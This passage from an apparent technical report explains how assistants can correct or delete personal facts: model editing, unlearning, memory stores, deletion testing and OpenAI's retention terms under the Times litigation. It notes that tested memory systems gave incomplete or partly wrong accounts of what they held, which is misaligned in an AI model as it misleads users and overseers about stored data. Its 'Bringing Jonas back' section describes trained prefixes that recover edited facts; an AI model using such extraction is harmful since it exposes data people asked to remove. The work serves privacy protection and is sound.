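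2. It runs the sentence again with random noise added to the tokens of "Mara". The model can no longer tell whom the sentence is about, so "Jonas" becomes less likely.
3. It keeps the noise but restores one hidden state from the first run. If "Jonas" becomes likely again, that state carries the fact. The software repeats this for every token and layer.

The noise lowered the probability of the original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, and little came from attention, which moves information between tokens.

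### Writing the new fact

ROME treats one feed-forward layer as a table. Its weight matrix W takes a key k, a list of numbers that represents the subject, and returns a value v = Wk, which represents what the model knows about that subject. An edit takes three steps:

1. The software computes Mara's key k\* by averaging the layer's keys for her name over a set of short random texts that end with it.
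2. It searches for a value v\* that makes the model continue "Mara's partner is" with "Elias". A penalty keeps the continuation of "Mara is a" the same.
3. It finds the new matrix Ŵ that satisfies Ŵk\* = v\* and changes the values for other keys as little as possible.

The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*),

where C summarizes the keys that the layer usually receives, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For someone else's key k, the value moves by the same difference, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. If that ratio is 0.02 for Priya, her entry shifts by 2% as much as Mara's.

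MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many facts at once. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the desired values as the columns of M₁, it adds

Δ = (M₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

to W, where C₀ is a scaled version of C that sets how strongly the old entries count. MEMIT doesn't force each new value exactly, but balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones, and it spreads the change over several layers. After 10,000 invented facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% for ROME. For similar subjects that nobody had edited, the true answer stayed ahead in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before the edits.

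### Protecting what the model already knows

AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, allows changes only in directions that the existing keys K₀ don't use. It chooses a projection P for which PK₀ = 0, so that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

and the old entries stay the same. The *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers only the sample of knowledge used to compute P. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, found a more basic flaw. Real keys use every direction at least a little, so AlphaEdit has to treat rarely used directions as unused, and every edit disturbs the old entries slightly. BetaEdit adds a penalty for this disturbance. It also protects earlier edits and recomputes P every 1,000 edits.

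The table shows the percentage of edits that worked when made one at a time in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. All three methods took earlier edits into account.

| Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 |

A zero means the editing ruined the model. Success rates in this field can also overstate how well editing works. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that success rates dropped for every method when the model had to write the whole answer itself, without the test supplying the correct earlier tokens.

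The limit of thousands of edits may not apply to Mara, even though she might need only a few dozen in ten years, because each edit in these benchmarks concerns a different subject and nearly all of hers would concern Mara. The model processes her name before the word "partner", so her partner, job and address share one key. If two edits require different values for that key, a least-squares method tends toward their average, which may express neither fact.

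Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly for several edits to one subject. They measured a similar collision by attaching edits to the last word of the prompt, often "is", which many prompts share. After 300 edits, only 54.7% worked, and by 2,000 edits the model was ruined. For Mara, the software should search for one value that expresses all her new facts.

### What should change along with Mara's partner

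| Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Who is Elias's partner? | Mara |
| Who are her in-laws? | Elias's family |
| Who is coming on the summer holiday? | Probably Elias, unless she has other plans |
| Where does she live? | Depends on whether she has moved |
| Who is her emergency contact? | Whoever she last named, perhaps still Jonas |
| Who is her daughter's father? | Jonas |
| Who went to the lake with her three years ago? | Jonas |

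The first two answers follow from the edit. No rule can supply the address or the emergency contact, so the software would have to ask Mara and perhaps make a separate edit for each. The last two answers must not change.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether models handle the consequences of a changed fact. They counted only edits that had worked and questions about facts the model had known beforehand. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 XL.

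| Test | Mara's case | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow logically | Elias's partner is Mara | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Facts about the new person | Her partner's sister is Elias's sister | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Facts reached through the subject | The partner of her daughter's mother is Elias | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other facts about the subject | Her employer is the same | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The last row is the most worrying, because a successful edit made the model get more than 60% of these unrelated facts about the same subject wrong. Larger models did better, but average accuracy for the editing methods was only 38% to 66%. Well-known subjects were also harder to edit consistently. With ROME on GPT-J, the model got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects, but only 5.5% for popular ones. Mara is probably the best-known subject in a model trained on her mail, so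 facts about her may be especially hard to edit consistently. The models tested are old, but *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) still lists the failure to update related facts as a limitation of editing.

### Deducing a deleted relationship

A model can deduce a deleted fact from others that remain in its weights, just as an assistant could infer Jonas's diagnosis from the remaining messages. If an edit deletes the fact that Lea is Jonas's sister but leaves the fact that Ruth is the mother of both, the model can still deduce that Lea and Jonas are siblings.

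*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* tests deep unlearning, which means removing a fact so that it no longer follows from the remaining facts. The benchmark uses 100 invented people, 400 family relationships, 300 other facts such as birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules, such as "if Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child." It measures recall, the share of a minimal set of necessary deletions that the method made, and accuracy, the share of all other facts that the model kept.

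The researchers removed 55 relationships, one at a time, with four unlearning methods on four models. No method reached 80% on both recall and accuracy. When recall was at least 80%, the best average accuracy was 77%, so removing one relationship also made the model lose almost a quarter of the other facts. Accuracy fell more on the other family relationships than on birthplaces and jobs.

Newer work uses larger models and real text. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, removed 100 facts about relationships in the Harry Potter books from each of two models. Their system asks the model about people connected to the target and also reads names from its hidden states. It then lists the chains of facts that lead to the target and removes the set that breaks every chain at the lowest cost. These are the results when NPO did the removing:

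| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B: forgetting | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby facts kept | Gemma4-31B: forgetting | Gemma4-31B: nearby facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Target and everything that supports it | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and the cheapest cut | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

A forgetting score of 1 means every tested chain was broken. Removing all the support achieved this in Gemma but ruined the model. The cut is a better compromise, though its score of 0.70 means many relationships can still be deduced. On Qwen, the average forgetting score across five methods fell from 0.92 to 0.73 when the number of targets rose from 100 to 200. When the researchers trained only an adapter instead of all the weights, NPO with the cut scored just 0.34, which is a bad sign for a model like Mara's.

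### Bringing Jonas back

A successful edit can leave the old fact in the model. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a prefix of 16 artificial embeddings, placed before the question, to bring out the answer from before the edit. They trained it on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, with three models and five editing methods. In 80% of cases, the model's top answer was again the one from before the edit.

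A prefix made of ordinary text worked in 49% of cases, and anyone who has it can paste it into a chat window. Finding one requires access to the model's weights and many edits whose old answers are known. Mara's model wouldn't contain that many edits, but someone with a copy of it could make them.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) proposes that the original fact stays encoded, but the edit makes the model attend so strongly to the edited information that the old fact doesn't surface. Mara may not mind this if she only wants a correction, but editing a model, like replacing an entry in a memory store, doesn't delete the old fact.

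Further training can also undo an edit. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) compared 254 combinations of models, editing methods and training. In one case, training a LoRA adapter on unrelated questions reduced the share of working AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2 from 93% to 50%. With 100 edits in the same model, MEMIT lost about 10 percentage points and AlphaEdit 35. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because they lie in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, so later training can overwrite them freely.

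*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) likewise found that models retain edited facts less well than facts from their original training. As with unlearning, the provider would have to repeat its tests after every update. It would also have to keep old mail about Jonas out of the new training data, or the model would learn the old fact again.

### When the memory store and the weights disagree

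The provider could leave the weights alone and save "Mara's partner is Elias, since May" in the memory store. Cohen and colleagues tested the same idea by stating the new fact in the prompt before each question. With this method, a Llama model with 7 billion weights scored 29 percentage points higher on the ripple tests than it did with ROME. The model could reason from the fact in the prompt, whereas ROME had changed only one stored association.

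The old fact can still interfere. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse on every task that needed knowledge when the prompt contradicted what they had learned. GPT-5.2 lost about 31 percentage points when it had to follow a prompt that implausibly contradicted its knowledge. The prompt also influenced models that were told to rely on their own knowledge. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a model resists new information more when it has seen the old fact often and in a consistent form. Years of mail about Jonas would meet both conditions.

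When the memory store and the model's weights disagree about something that can change, the system should use the memory store, because only the memory store's records have dates. The prompt should state that the record is current and overrides anything the model learned earlier.

A new fact can still conflict with a model's old belief after it is put into the weights. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* cites tests of Doc-to-LoRA, which turns documents into adapters. Accuracy on facts that contradicted the original model fell from 68% to 16% as the model's old belief grew stronger. The paper recommends keeping written records authoritative, partly because a provider needs them to recreate the trained version for each new model. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) describes a system that keeps stable knowledge in trained memory and changing facts in a written store.

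Speed is a weak reason to edit one user's weights. MEMIT needed 7.4 hours for 10,000 facts, or less than three seconds each, but checking the consequences of an edit takes much longer. If the wrong fact is in an adapter that can be retrained in under an hour, the provider can correct the training text and retrain. Editing makes more sense when the model can't look anything up, as with a small model that suggests words while Mara types.

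Model editing may also suit preferences better than relationships. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) reports that edited preferences worked better than prompts in long conversations and when a question only hinted at the preference. If Mara becomes a vegetarian, the change should affect every recipe and restaurant suggestion, even when a search of her memory store misses it, and a mistake would only give her a bad suggestion. *PersonaEdit* (2026) warns that many edits for one user can make a model forget other things, so it selects a few representative preferences to edit. The provider should still keep a record of each edited preference in the memory store so it can repeat the edit after the next model update.

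## Testing a deletion and choosing between methods

After a provider deletes Jonas's new address, 14 Harbour Road, it has to check that the deletion worked. Asking the assistant where he lives isn't enough, because the assistant may still have the address but fail to find it. An assistant that never had the address would also pass this test.

### A test plan for one request

Software can run the test inside Mara's account and report only whether the address came up, so no employee has to read her messages.

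1. Before the deletion, ask for the address in several ways. Also ask about things that should survive, such as Mara's sister's address. Set aside any question the assistant can't answer, as BEMULA did with its control conversations.
2. After the deletion, search the messages, summaries, profile entries and saved plans for the address in every likely spelling. Look for embeddings whose text is gone.
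3. Ask the first questions again, then reworded and indirect ones, such as "How long is the drive to Jonas's?" Include tasks that would use the address, such as planning a Sunday on which Mara returns his boxes.
4. Give the model every remaining entry about Jonas and ask it to work out the address. In MemCut, memories supported many answers that the assistant didn't give.
5. Ask again about the things that should survive.
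6. Repeat the checks after the next mailbox import, after the next training run, and after the date by which the provider has promised to remove the last copies.

A test that uses yes-or-no questions should include decoys. An assistant that agrees that Jonas lives on Harbour Road might agree to any street, so the software should also ask about invented streets and check whether the assistant agrees more readily to the real one.

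If the assistant has an adapter, the software should also run the test questions with the memory store switched off, so that any leak must come from the weights. An unlearned model should still pass the same test after a little fine-tuning.

The test can also undo the deletion, because a question like "Does Jonas live at 14 Harbour Road?" contains the address, and many assistants save what users ask. The provider should therefore switch off saving during the test, or test a copy of the account and delete the copy afterwards. Mara can test in a temporary chat, which can use existing memories but doesn't create or update any, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

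### What sixty clean answers show

Suppose the assistant would reveal the address in response to a share p of the questions that people might ask. The chance that n independent questions all get clean answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the leak rate is the value of p at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Sixty clean answers therefore still allow a leak rate of about 5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean answers, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even a 1% rate matters if the subject comes up often, because the chance of at least one leak over 100 questions would be 63%.

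The formula assumes that the questions are independent and resemble the ones people will ask. Sixty rewordings of "Where does Jonas live?" are far from independent, because a search that misses the profile entry once will probably miss it every time. If they are equivalent to only six independent questions, the bound is 39%. The bound also doesn't cover someone who keeps trying until one question works. If the test does find a leak, the provider has to delete the leftover copy and restart the count with new questions.

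A provider can estimate how often its deletions fail by testing a random sample of them. If it tests 300 thoroughly and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of its deletions fail in a way the test would detect. Searching stored records doesn't require this kind of estimate, since software can read all of them.

### How memory systems handle corrections and deletions

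*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten benchmarks for memory systems, includes before-and-after questions of this kind. The questions cover 100 invented histories, half about someone's personal life and half about a software project. In each one, the user mentions a chain of facts that depend on each other, then changes one fact and asks the assistant to forget another. GPT-5.6-Luna answered the questions and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

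A deletion counted only if the assistant had known the fact beforehand. An assistant with no memory scored zero for forgetting under this rule, but would have scored 94% without it.

The last column comes from a separate test with 320 scenarios, in which the user asked what the memory held on some topic.

| System | Deletions that worked (%) | Corrections that worked (%) | Score for describing its contents (%) |
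|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history in the prompt | 0 | 0.6 | 84.0 |
| Mem0 | 0 | 2.4 | 80.7 |
| Letta | 19 | 3.7 | 65.9 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0 | 3.7 | 81.6 |
| MilaMem | 47 | 3.1 | 82.6 |

The zeros for deletion have simple causes. A history in the prompt has no delete function, and HippoRAG 2 deletes a passage only if the request contains its exact text. Mem0 can delete a record by its identifier, but the researchers hadn't connected that function. As with BEMULA, the results therefore apply to typed requests, not delete buttons.

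MilaMem, the researchers' own prototype, did best. It hides up to five matching records from search but keeps the originals in a log, which is restriction rather than deletion. The test measured only answers, so it couldn't distinguish the two.

The correction scores are low partly because the questions were about facts that depended on the changed one. If Mara told such a system about Elias, the test question would be who is joining her for the holidays, not who her partner is. An answer also failed if it gave the old value alongside the new one. The last column shows that even the best system gave an incomplete or partly wrong account of what it held, which is a reason to inspect the records directly.

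Goel and colleagues also tested rules about what to save, such as "Do not retain the user's health information." They combined 96 short facts with 12 rules, each banning one category. Without a filter, nothing kept MilaMem from saving the banned facts. When a language model checked each fact first, the system could still recall at most 15 of the 96 banned facts, but it also lost about 16% of the permitted ones. A rule such as "save no home address for this contact" would probably work less well, because the model would also have to identify whom a fact is about.

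A second kind of rule acts when the assistant retrieves a memory, and lets sensitive information through only if the task clearly needs it. In 729 tasks that involved writing a message to someone, this rule cut the share of messages with an inappropriate disclosure from 58% to 32%, while the share of helpful messages fell slightly, from 75% to 70%. All these results come from one run per system, and nobody checked the automatic grades against human ones.

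### What OpenAI promises

*Memory in ChatGPT* and OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* give different terms for each kind of stored information.

| What Mara does | What OpenAI promises | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | Removes it from view at once and schedules permanent deletion within 30 days | Memories saved from the chat, and data that OpenAI has already separated from her account or must keep for security or legal reasons |
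| Deletes a saved memory | Stops using it for personalization | The original chat, and logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | Schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and any saved memories |
| Chooses "Don't mention this again" | Mentions the information less | The source |
| Disconnects an app | Stops future access | Past chats that used the app's content |

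A tester should check files separately, because a copy in the user's Library can remain after the chat is deleted, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. If a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may also create new memories from old chats. The tester should therefore repeat the questions after 30 days and after any change to the memory settings.

These promises concern stored data. They don't commit OpenAI to removing a deleted chat's influence from a model it has already trained on that chat.

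### Copies that the assistant can't reach

Questioning the assistant won't reveal copies it has no access to, the most common of which are backups. If the provider restores Mara's account from a backup made before the deletion, Jonas's address returns too, so the provider has to reapply every deletion made since the backup before it reopens the account. Server logs may also contain the address if they record whole prompts.

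Some copies are outside the provider's control. Mara may have exported her memories and loaded them into another company's assistant, in which case Jonas has to ask that company separately. She may have sent the Sunday plan to a friend helping with the boxes, or the family tablet may hold a downloaded copy. The provider can tell her about exports and shared links it has on record, but she has to deal with them herself.

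A court can also order a provider to keep data it would otherwise delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and it and other news publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of copying. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI save everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats users had deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said it would do so without an order.

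On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. She declined to reconsider a few days later, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan.

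The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It also covered developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, unless OpenAI had agreed to store none of their data. The Enterprise and Edu versions were exempt. OpenAI kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

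The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to save new data. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that duty on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving data from accounts linked to a list of website domains, wherever the users were.

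The exception depends on the user's location. If Mara deleted a chat about Jonas in Boston in June 2025, OpenAI had to keep it even if Jonas lived in Berlin. The assistant could still answer every question in a deletion test without revealing anything from the chat, because it doesn't search the separate system where the chat is kept.

The dispute over evidence continued after the order ended. In January 2026 the court upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported an order for 88 million more in March.

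In July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalize OpenAI, alleging that it kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the case was still undecided in early November.

A provider under such an order shouldn't tell Jonas that it has deleted his address. It can say that the assistant no longer has access to the address, that a court requires the company to keep a copy, and that it will delete the copy when the order allows.

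### When the deletion record names the person

The provider needs some record of Jonas's request, because the GDPR requires it to be able to show that it complied. The software also needs a way to recognise his address if it reappears. But a log entry that reads "Removed 14 Harbour Road at Jonas's request" still contains the address he wanted removed, and also records that he asked for its removal.

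The log and the blocklist need different information, so the provider should store them separately. The log can consist of a request number, the date, the type of information, the number of records deleted and the test results. It doesn't need the address or a copy of Jonas's passport. The provider can delete the log once the time for complaints and legal claims has passed.

The blocklist has to last as long as Mara's mailbox stays connected. The provider should store the secret key for its codes separately from the list and use a different key for each account, so that nobody can tell by comparing lists that Jonas appears in several of them. When Mara closes her account, the provider can destroy both the list and its key. Until then, anyone who has both can check whether a particular address is on the list, so the codes are still personal data and few employees should have access to them.

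The test questions also contain the address, so the provider should encrypt them and delete them after the last round of tests. Undoing changes raises a similar problem, because software can restore a deleted entry only if it has kept a copy. Ding and colleagues want assistants to delete every copy of an entry but also to keep changes traceable enough to reverse. For Jonas's address, the provider has to make the deletion irreversible.

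### Choosing a method

| Method | Speed | Scope | Harm to the rest | Resistance to recovery | Proof | Repeated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory deletion | Immediate hiding; removal of all copies can take weeks | One fact and its recorded copies | Small if the software rebuilds shared summaries | Strong, unless other entries imply the fact or an import restores it | Search of the records, plus questions | Good |
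| Restriction | Immediate | Any stored fact, with conditions | Somewhat less helpful answers | Weak, because the fact remains | Questions only | Good |
| Adapter deletion | Seconds | Everything the adapter learned | Loses all of it | Strong, unless someone merged or copied the adapter | Training record and a check for copies | Once per adapter |
| Retraining | Under an hour for one user; much longer for a large model | Any chosen messages | Small | Strong, if the record of influences is complete | Training record | Good, but costs the same each time |
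| Approximate unlearning | Often faster than retraining a large model | Chosen text, with effects on similar text | Moderate to severe | Often weak against fine-tuning | Tests only | Damage builds up |
| Editing | Seconds per fact, plus checking | One fact; related facts need their own edits | Can damage other facts about the same person | Weak | Tests only | Poor for many facts about one person |

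For Jonas's address and diagnosis, the provider should restrict the information at once, then delete the records and everything made from them. It should also retrain any adapter that was trained on his messages, this time without them, or delete the adapter if it was trained on nothing else. Approximate unlearning is a last resort for a large shared model.

When Priya changes employers, the software should replace the record in the memory store rather than edit the weights. To test the change, it should ask the model where she works now and where she worked two years ago, and check that both answers are right. If Priya asks the provider to remove her 100 messages, it should delete them from the memory store and retrain the part of the model that contains Mara's office mail. Since Mara has left that job, she may prefer to delete the whole office adapter.

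Mara wants to keep her father's messages, apart from her brother's test result, so restriction suits them best. The software can test the restriction by sending the assistant 60 varied requests about weekends, presents and recipes, and counting how often it mentions her father unasked. The software should then ask for one of his stories. If the assistant can't quote it, the restriction has hidden too much. Mara should also keep his messages out of any adapter, because the restriction wouldn't apply there.
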